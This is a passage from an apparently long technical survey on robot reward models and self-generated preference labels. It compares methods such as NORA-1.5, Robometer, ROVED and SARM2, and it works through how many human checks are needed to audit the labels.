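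The vision network adds errors. With the same human evidence, replacing it with another pretrained network reduced success from 96.7% to 68.7% on cube lifting, and from 72.0% to 42.7% on the nut task, where the policy had started at 39.3%. The method also needs some good behaviour to rank. On ten longer tasks with a large pretrained robot policy, it raised average success from 50.5% to 72.1%. But success stayed below 4% on the one task where none of the robot's 20 recorded attempts had succeeded.

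### Predicted goals and expert actions

Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *NORA-1.5*, combined two sources of labels whose weaknesses differ. NORA-1.5 is a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot actions. At each recorded moment, it proposes several short action sequences, and a program ranks them in two ways:

- **Predicted goal:** a world model, which is a network that predicts the result of an action, estimates what the camera would see after the sequence. The score is higher the closer this prediction is to an image of the goal. The goal can be the end of the task or a subgoal, which is the frame the expert reached a few steps later.
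- **Expert action:** the score is higher the closer the sequence is to what the expert did at that moment.

The combined score gives the expert action half as much weight as the predicted goal. The policy trains directly on the resulting preferences, so there is no separate reward model to reinforce.

Hung and colleagues explain that closeness to expert actions can bias a policy towards one demonstrated path and gives no guidance once the robot leaves that path. The predicted goal allows other paths but depends on a world model trained on limited data.

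| Source of preferences | Three simulated tasks | Moving one object near another | Real arm, 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 78.7% | 56.9% |
| End goal | 76.4% | 73.9% | not tested |
| Subgoal | 78.7% | 81.8% | not tested |
| Expert action | 81.2% | 86.0% | 57.7% |
| End goal and expert action | 82.8% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| Subgoal and expert action | 79.0% | 83.0% | 70.0% |

The second column covers one of the three simulated tasks in the first. Preferences based on the end goal alone made the robot worse at that task, probably because it also requires avoiding obstacles, and an image of the finished task doesn't show how the robot got there. Adding expert actions more than made up for this. The two sources had made different errors, as the test of independence requires. But combining them didn't help when the researchers varied the look of the simulated scenes. The end goal and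 the expert action each gave 72.5% alone, and the combination gave 71.9%.

On the real arm, labels based only on closeness to the recorded expert actions added one success in 130 attempts. The policy had already learned to imitate recordings of the same robot, so these labels may have given it little new information. With the predicted subgoal added, the policy succeeded 17 more times than the untreated policy. The subgoal images also come from the expert recordings, so the two sources aren't fully independent of each other.

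### General robot reward models

A designer could use a reward model trained on many robots and tasks instead of building a labeller for each task. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three such models on real-robot videos that human evaluators had scored from 0 to 100. ReWiND learned from successful demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress.

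The three models ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the human evaluators 72% to 77% of the time on pick-and-place tasks, where guessing would give 50%, as it would on every task. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. The models mostly erred by giving rewards that were too high. For example, all three gave high rewards when a two-armed robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid. If three labellers all overrate behaviour that looks like progress, their agreement is weak evidence, for the same reason as agreement within an ensemble.

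This shared error may come from the training labels. A simple way to label a successful demonstration is by time, so that frame 30 of 100 gets a progress label of 0.3. This works as long as the robot keeps advancing, but a network can fit such labels by learning how late in the video a frame looks. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ranked whole attempts well enough to be used for selecting or filtering them. But their scores for individual moments followed the course of the attempt more closely than the actual state of the task, and none of the evaluators signalled when the video didn't show what mattered. A reward model trained on labels from such an evaluator can learn the same shortcut, however many labels it gets.

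The usual measure of quality can hide the problem, because it checks whether scores rise over the course of a successful video. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, provide a clear example. They trained one version of their reward model, Robometer, only to estimate progress, and another version on comparisons as well. The comparisons needed no new human labels:

- an expert's attempt is better than a failed attempt at the same task;
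- a video that matches the instruction is better than a video of a different task;
- a video playing forwards is better than the same video with a stretch rewound.

| Training of Robometer | Correlation between score and time | Agreement with the true ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

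The last column is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if half are. Without ties, the improvement from 0.31 to 0.64 means the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 66% to 82%. The correlation with time barely changed.

Robometer's comparisons are synthetic, but they aren't self-generated. The label for a rewound video follows from how the program made the video, so an error in the reward model can't change it. But the comparisons cover only the differences built into them, so the model can't learn from any of the three kinds which of two successful attempts a person would prefer. Tian and colleagues also doubt that altered demonstrations resemble a real robot's failures. That mismatch may explain why adding real failures helped Robometer further.

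These differences between labellers affect what a robot learns. In a test on a real arm, training on Robometer's rewards raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, while training on those from RoboReward, another general reward model, raised it to 55%. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake. But Robometer doesn't help on every task. When Progress-Guided Preference Generation used it as the source of labels, the policy improved from 42.7% to 85.3% at moving a can but fell from 44.0% to 38.7% at lifting a cube.

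Labels from a single general model can contradict each other. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, had GPT-5-mini score robot videos from 1 to 5 and also compare them directly in pairs. On 20.15% of the pairs, the scores implied the opposite of the direct comparison, so the two sets of labels can't both be more than about 90% accurate. For several vision-language models, direct comparisons agreed better with human rankings than scores did, which makes them a better source of preference labels than score differences.

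Wang and colleagues remove the conflicts by changing the scores to fit the comparisons. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and the videos' scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The method averages the two scores that are out of order and rounds the result up, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5. This guarantees that no reversals remain in the training data, but it improves the scores only if the comparisons were right. A small model trained on the corrected data chose the better of two trajectories 83.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% when trained on the uncorrected data. GPT-5-mini, which had labelled the training data, also reached 82.4%.

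The small model learned from GPT-5-mini, so the two probably share many errors, and using one to check the other would be a weak test. Other general reward models are related in less obvious ways. Robometer, RoboReward and this small model all start from versions of the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and Robometer and RoboReward also learned partly from the same collections of robot recordings. A designer who combines all three may therefore not have three independent sources of evidence.

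### When an outside labeller becomes circular

An outside labeller with fixed parameters, such as GPT-4o-mini, can be wrong, but the reward model can't cause it to make new kinds of errors. The reward model's current scores don't affect the labeller's answer to a given question about two segments. The robot's training affects only which questions the labeller gets.

This protection disappears if someone retrains the labeller on the reward model's labels. Suppose an outside labeller for the drawer task weights progress at 2 and speed at 0.5. On the pair where segment A is one unit ahead on progress but 3.5 units slower, its margin for A is 0.25, so it correctly chooses A. The reward model chooses B with 99.3% confidence. If the labeller trains once on that answer, with a learning rate of 1, its weights become about (1.44, 2.47) and its margin becomes −7.2, so it chooses B with more than 99.9%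 confidence. A smaller learning rate would slow the change but not reverse it. The two models now agree on this pair, so a program that requires agreement would accept the wrong label.

The risk of retraining on the robot's behaviour depends on who or what evaluates that behaviour. A world model can learn from new recordings without becoming circular, because the camera, not the reward model, records what happened after each action. The world model gets better at predicting consequences but doesn't learn which ones people want. Labels from human demonstrations would become circular if a program added the robot attempts that the reward model scored highest to the demonstration set. Once the set included a fast sweep, every later fast sweep would match a demonstration, and the labels would confirm the reward model's existing preference.

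One experiment by Tian and colleagues gave GVL its own scores as examples but avoided circularity by using a person's preferences to select them. The researchers wanted to make GVL's scores less generous, so they showed it examples of failure. Written descriptions of typical failures helped little. Adding videos of real failures improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks but not on the hardest ones. The largest gains on the hard tasks, about 10% for pouring and tool use, came from also showing it how a failed attempt should score at each moment. No such scores existed, so the researchers had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the two attempts as a human evaluator had. If they had used GVL's usual ranking to select the scores, the examples would have taught it to repeat its existing errors.

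## How much human feedback is needed, and where should it go?

A reward model that labels its own data still needs human labels to train it before it generates any labels, to correct it as the robot's behaviour changes, and to check how many of its labels are right. Each use calls for different pairs of segments. For example, difficult pairs are often the most useful for correction, but the model's accuracy on them doesn't show how accurate it is on ordinary pairs. The labels used for checking also have to stay out of training, since a model can fit the labels it trains on and still get other pairs wrong.

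### Starting the model

A reward model has to be reasonably accurate before its own labels can help. The theorem by Wei and colleagues, for instance, requires fewer than a third of the labels in each class to be wrong. A small test gives a rough idea of whether a model meets that condition. If a person labels 30 new pairs and the model gets 3 of them wrong, its error rate on such pairs is below about 24%, with 95% confidence. If it gets 6 wrong, the upper limit is about 36%, so the test can't rule out an error rate above a third even though the model was right on 80% of the pairs.

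Automatic filtering doesn't remove the need for these first labels. *Preference VLM* (2025) reports an experiment with no human labels, in which a vision-language model compared the robot's segments and a filter like RIME's kept or reversed its answers depending on the reward model's predictions. The robot improved very little because the reward model had already learned from bad labels, so filtering by its predictions amplified their errors. The full system received 250 human labels at the start and up to 750 more during training, and it matched PEBBLE trained on 2,000 labels. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first 250, because the system also used human labels to improve the vision-language model throughout training.

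### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Once the model has started, a program usually decides which pairs a person should judge next. The standard method trains an ensemble of reward models on the same labels and picks the pairs on which their predictions vary most. A related measure, information gain, estimates how much an answer would narrow down the range of plausible reward models. Write $p_k$ for the probability that network $k$ gives to segment A, $\bar p$ for the average over $M$ networks, and $H$ for entropy. The information gain is then

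$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

It is high when the networks are each confident but disagree. The table shows both measures for three pairs, with entropy in bits. The last pair is the one from the drawer example that three networks all got wrong.

| Probability of A in three networks | Standard deviation | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
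| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.020, 0.003, 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

A person's answer on the first pair would favour one network over another. On the last pair, a person's answer would contradict all three networks, but the pair scores close to zero on every measure, so a program that ranks pairs by any of these measures would send it to a person late or never.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* measures how much it helps to choose pairs by information gain. Its method, PreferenceEKF, trains one network, rather than an ensemble, on eight labelled pairs. It records how the weights change during training and finds the 200 directions in which they vary most. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking an uncertain quantity through noisy measurements, then estimates the best position along those directions and its uncertainty.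 PreferenceEKF draws 100 possible reward models from this estimate, uses them to pick the most informative pair, and updates the estimate with that pair's label.

The researchers compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 sets of simulated recordings. Each method received 60 more labels from a program that made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of pairs. The score was the log-probability that the reward model gave to 3,000 test labels, averaged over the course of labelling and normalised. Overall, PreferenceEKF made better use of its labels than every method except last-layer sampling, which did about as well but took 780 minutes instead of 12. Little of this advantage came from choosing the pairs:

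| Method | What represents the uncertainty | Gain over random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Five separate networks | 0.12 |
| Laplace approximation | A bell curve around one trained network | 0.04 |
| Last-layer sampling | Many versions of the network's last layer | 0.03 |
| PreferenceEKF | A bell curve over 200 directions | 0.01 |
| Dropout | One network with random parts switched off | −0.02 |

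The last two differences could easily be due to chance. When the program chose pairs by disagreement instead, PreferenceEKF again did no better than with random pairs. With labels from a crowd of real people, no method gained from choosing its pairs. The researchers suspect the crowd's preferences were too varied for any of the methods to represent. In a further test, policies trained on the five methods' reward models performed about equally well.

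Replacing some chosen pairs with random ones would therefore have barely worsened PreferenceEKF's results. It would have worsened the ensemble's results more, and most robot methods in this literature use ensembles.

### Random and confident pairs

Some of the pairs people judge should still be chosen at random, because random selection doesn't depend on the networks being uncertain where they are wrong. Others should come from the pairs on which the model is most confident. Suppose one pair in ten passes the confidence threshold, and 10% of the labels on those pairs are wrong. A person would have to judge 100 random pairs, on average, to find one of these errors, but only 10 of the pairs that passed.

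In a round of 20 questions, a program might choose 12 by disagreement, 4 at random from recent behaviour, and 4 from the confident pairs. After ten rounds, a person would have judged 40 confident pairs. If 10% of the labels on confident pairs were wrong throughout, the chance of having found at least one error would be about 98.5%. At an error rate of 2%, it would be only 55%, so a designer who expects rare but serious errors should assign more of the questions to confident pairs.

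Finding an error doesn't guarantee that training will correct it. When a human label contradicts a prediction made with 99.3% confidence, the cross-entropy loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.993 with respect to the margin. PreferenceEKF's update includes an extra factor of $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 for a 50% prediction but only about 0.007 at 99.3% confidence, so the method learns little from a confident pair even when the human label contradicts the prediction. Designers who send confident pairs to people should train on the answers with a loss that still responds strongly when a label contradicts a confident prediction.

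### ROVED: asking about the pairs a filter can't settle

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, developed ROVED, the successor to the system in *Preference VLM*. Most of its labels come from a vision-language embedding model, a network that turns images and text into vectors so that a picture of an open door lies near the words "open the door". A more reliable but expensive labeller, the oracle, judges some of the rest:

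1. The robot takes 1,000 random steps and 5,000 steps of exploration. The oracle then labels 250 pairs, which train the reward model and two small layers on top of the embedding model.
2. Every 3,000 steps, a program draws 128 pairs of 50-step segments. The embedding model scores each camera image by how well it matches the task description, and the program labels the segment with the higher total as better.
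3. RIME's filter compares these labels with the reward model's predictions. It keeps the plausible ones and reverses the least plausible.
4. The program sends up to 32 of the remaining pairs to the oracle.
5. The reward model trains on the kept, reversed and oracle labels. The layers on top of the embedding model train only on the oracle's labels and on a task that needs no labels, which is to predict the robot's action from the images before and after it.

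The last step avoids one kind of circularity. The embedding model never trains on the reward model's preferences, so it can't learn the reward model's errors from them.

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight Meta-world tasks, with five runs each. On most tasks, it matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle queries. It saved 63.5% of queries for pressing a button, 66.6% for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% for opening a drawer. SURF did worse than ROVED on every task with the same number of oracle queries, and the embedding model alone didn't solve the tasks. Starting from an embedding model that had already adapted to a related task saved more queries. In the best case, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 2,500 queries instead of 25,000.

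Ghosh and colleagues say the oracle can be a person or a large vision-language model, but they describe no human annotators. The main experiments follow PEBBLE's procedure in simulation, so the oracle was almost certainly a scripted teacher, and the 80% figure measures savings in simulated labels. Even the reduced number of comparisons would be a lot of work for a person, since 2,500 take nearly three hours at four seconds each. In a separate test with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, ROVED did at least as well with 10,000 queries as an earlier method did with 20,000. Each query took about five seconds, so this saved roughly 14 hours of waiting.

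The filter also keeps some important pairs from reaching the oracle. If the embedding model and the reward model both rank a fast sweep above a steady push, the program keeps that label. If they disagree strongly, the program reverses the embedding model's label without consulting the oracle, even if that label correctly ranked the push higher. Strong disagreement between the two models is a good reason to ask a person, and ROVED could reserve part of each batch for these pairs.

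That change would probably not reduce performance much. When Ghosh and colleagues sent random pairs to the oracle, the robot did worse than when the filter chose them, but still reasonably well, and random selection could even outperform PEBBLE with the same number of queries.

Other tests show how labels go out of date. When the researchers removed the action-prediction task, the success rate rose at first and then fell. The oracle's labels described the behaviour of an early, poor policy, and the embedding model didn't generalise well to the behaviour of a better one. The success rate also fell late in training when the embedding model didn't adapt at all. With both kinds of training, performance stayed stable. Unlabelled recordings can help a labeller adapt to new behaviour, although they contain no evidence about what people want.

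### SARM2: one round of annotation

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SARM2*, describe a system that gets its detailed human feedback all at once, before the robot starts improving on its own. SARM2 is a reward model for a two-armed robot. It recognises the current action from camera images, choosing among 21 basic kinds such as picking up or folding, and estimates how much of the task remains. It doesn't learn from preference pairs or from its own labels, but the early annotations still have to cover the robot's later behaviour. The loop works as follows:

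1. A policy learns to imitate human demonstrations, using 20 hours of folding shorts or 10 hours of cleaning a whiteboard.
2. This policy makes about 100 attempts. People divide each recording into stretches, mark each stretch as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake, and record the final progress.
3. The reward model trains on these annotations and on half of its original data, then stays fixed.
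4. Separately, the original reward model scores the demonstrations, and the policy trains on the scores.
5. The improved policy makes about 100 attempts. The updated reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the scores.
6. The fifth step repeats until the policy succeeds often enough. A person resets the scene and watches for danger but annotates nothing more.

The annotation took two to three hours per task. After three rounds, Chen and colleagues compared SARM2 as a source of reward with Robometer, which they had trained further on the same annotations, and with a person's record of whether each attempt succeeded.

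| Successful attempts | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 20 |
| Demonstrations scored by SARM2 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Three rounds, recorded success | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Three rounds, Robometer | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| Three rounds, SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

In every round, people recorded whether each attempt succeeded, but these labels helped the policy much less than SARM2's scores, which drew on a few hours of work marking good and bad stretches of the task. Folding crumpled shorts takes minutes, and a single yes or no at the end doesn't show which movements helped.

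Chen and colleagues annotated the weakest policy because it failed in the most varied ways. While cleaning the whiteboard, it sometimes held the lower bar of the stand, so the board tilted with every stroke. No demonstration showed this grip, and the board still got cleaner, so a reward based only on progress might have favored it. The annotators marked these stretches as adjustment, which earns no reward, and the trained policy stopped using the grip.

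One round of annotation was enough for the flat shorts and the whiteboard, even as the policy changed over three rounds of training. The design helped, because a fixed reward model can't become more confident by training on its own labels, and a penalty kept the new policy close to the original one. With more rounds or a weaker penalty, the policy could move further from the annotated behaviour. The counts are also small, and twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

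Results for the crumpled shorts improved less. The reward model often failed to distinguish movements that flattened the cloth from those that didn't, so its scores stayed level or became noisy. Chen and colleagues also point to limited, uneven demonstrations and to folding skills that are hard to mark with their four categories. A second round of the same annotation might therefore not have fixed the problem.

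Chen and colleagues tested the reward model on 36 attempts per task. It correctly sorted 33 folding attempts and 30 whiteboard attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. But the attempts came from policies at different stages of imitation, not from the later rounds of the loop, where the reward model had to work without new annotations. Annotating 20 attempts from each new policy would take about half an hour and show whether the reward model's errors were growing. The policy's training also used a signal for whether each attempt succeeded, and Chen and colleagues don't say where that signal came from inside the loop. If a person supplied it, the loop depended on more human feedback than the single round of annotation.

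### Letting people interrupt the robot

A person watching the robot can also step in when it makes a mistake, even if every network is confident. *Old Experience, New Lessons* combines such interventions with labels that the policy generates for its own recordings. These labels are actions rather than preferences, but they carry the same risk that the policy will train on its own errors. The method's two safeguards, described earlier, are checking that later versions of the policy agree and using a range of acceptable actions.

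The researchers removed these safeguards one at a time, using fixed recordings of simulated tasks with corrections from a scripted teacher:

| Success rate | Fitting a square nut | Assembling three pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Human corrections only | 93.3% | 97.1% |
| With self-generated actions and both safeguards | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| Without the agreement check | 31.4% | 9.5% |
| With almost exact actions instead of a range | 59.4% | 36.3% |

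Self-generated actions raised the success rate by at most three percentage points here, while careless use of them lowered it by 34 to 88. On a can-moving task, imitating the accepted suggestions exactly reduced success from 99.8% to 11.9%, even though the suggestions had passed the agreement check. Errors probably entered one version of the policy and reappeared in the labels the next version generated.

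The gain was larger on a real tomato-picking robot, with a person supplying the corrections. The robot succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts when training used only the corrections that covered a whole planned sequence of actions. Adding partial corrections raised this to 12, and adding self-generated actions raised it to 16. The partial corrections, which the person had already provided, helped as much as the self-generated actions did, although 20 attempts are too few to measure either gain precisely.

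The paper proposes asking for more human help where versions of the policy disagree, but this would miss any error they share. A person can catch a shared error by intervening, but only if they recognise it and keep watching after the robot seems competent.

### Checking the labels

A person has to judge a random sample of the self-generated labels to measure how many are wrong, since none of these corrections does that. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 50 random checks are enough to find at least one error almost every time, because the chance of finding none is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

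Showing that errors are rare takes more labels. If $n$ checks find no error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of $r$ that solves

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05$$

which is roughly $3/n$.

| Checks without an error | Error rate is below | Time at four seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 3.0% | 7 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 minutes |

The limit holds only for the distribution of pairs the sample came from. Old held-out pairs are little help in judging behaviour the policy has learned since. Even a sample of current labels can miss a small group. If 2% of the labels involve a new way of moving and all of them are wrong, a random sample of 50 labels has a 36% chance of including none of them. If the reward model overrates that movement, the next policy will do more of it.

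Human mistakes can also cause disagreements with the robot's labels. If a person errs on one pair in ten, 300 perfect labels would still produce about 30 disagreements. A second person should judge the disputed pairs without seeing either earlier answer.

A designer also has to decide in advance what counts as failure. Rejecting the labels after a single confirmed error catches more problems but also rejects many good sets. With 50 checks, the chances of rejection are:

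| True error rate | Reject after one error | Reject after two errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 9% |
| 5% | 92% | 72% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 97% |

If an error rate of 1% is acceptable and 10% isn't, rejecting after two errors is the better rule. If a single wrong label could teach the robot something dangerous, even 300 checks without an error may not be enough.

### An audit after each policy update

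These calculations lead to a procedure for a system that trains on its own labels:

1. After each policy update, run the new policy and record its behaviour. Pause training of the reward model.
2. Let the reward model label pairs that include the new behaviour, using the same confidence threshold as in training.
3. Draw at least 50 of the labels that pass the threshold at random. These are confident pairs, so an ensemble's disagreement would rarely select them. Draw a separate sample from all the new pairs, because the policy also trains on scores for behaviour below the threshold.
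4. Have a person compare the segments without seeing the model's preference, and a second person judge any disputed pair.
5. If the labels pass, use them until the next policy update, then repeat the check with new pairs.
6. If they fail, discard all the self-generated labels, not only the ones that the check found to be wrong. Collect new human labels on similar pairs, retrain the reward model, generate new labels and check those.

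Retraining the reward model has to start from weights that the rejected labels never influenced. Deleting the labels doesn't undo their effect on the weights, so the model would generate the same errors again. The program also has to rescore the replay buffer with the retrained model, since the policy would otherwise keep learning from the old rewards.

The pairs that exposed the failure should stay out of the new training set. A model trained on them may get those pairs right and still have the underlying error, and the pairs would then be a poor test of whether the error was fixed.

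The human effort needed depends on how often the policy changes. In a loop with three large updates, like SARM2's, 50 checks per update means 150 judgements, though judging attempts that last minutes takes much longer than comparing short clips. On SURF's Window Open task, the teacher answered questions in 40 rounds. Fifty checks in every round would need 2,000 human labels, five times as many as the 400 that trained the reward model. Checking every fifth round would reduce this to 400, but a new error could spread through five rounds of labels before anyone looked for it.
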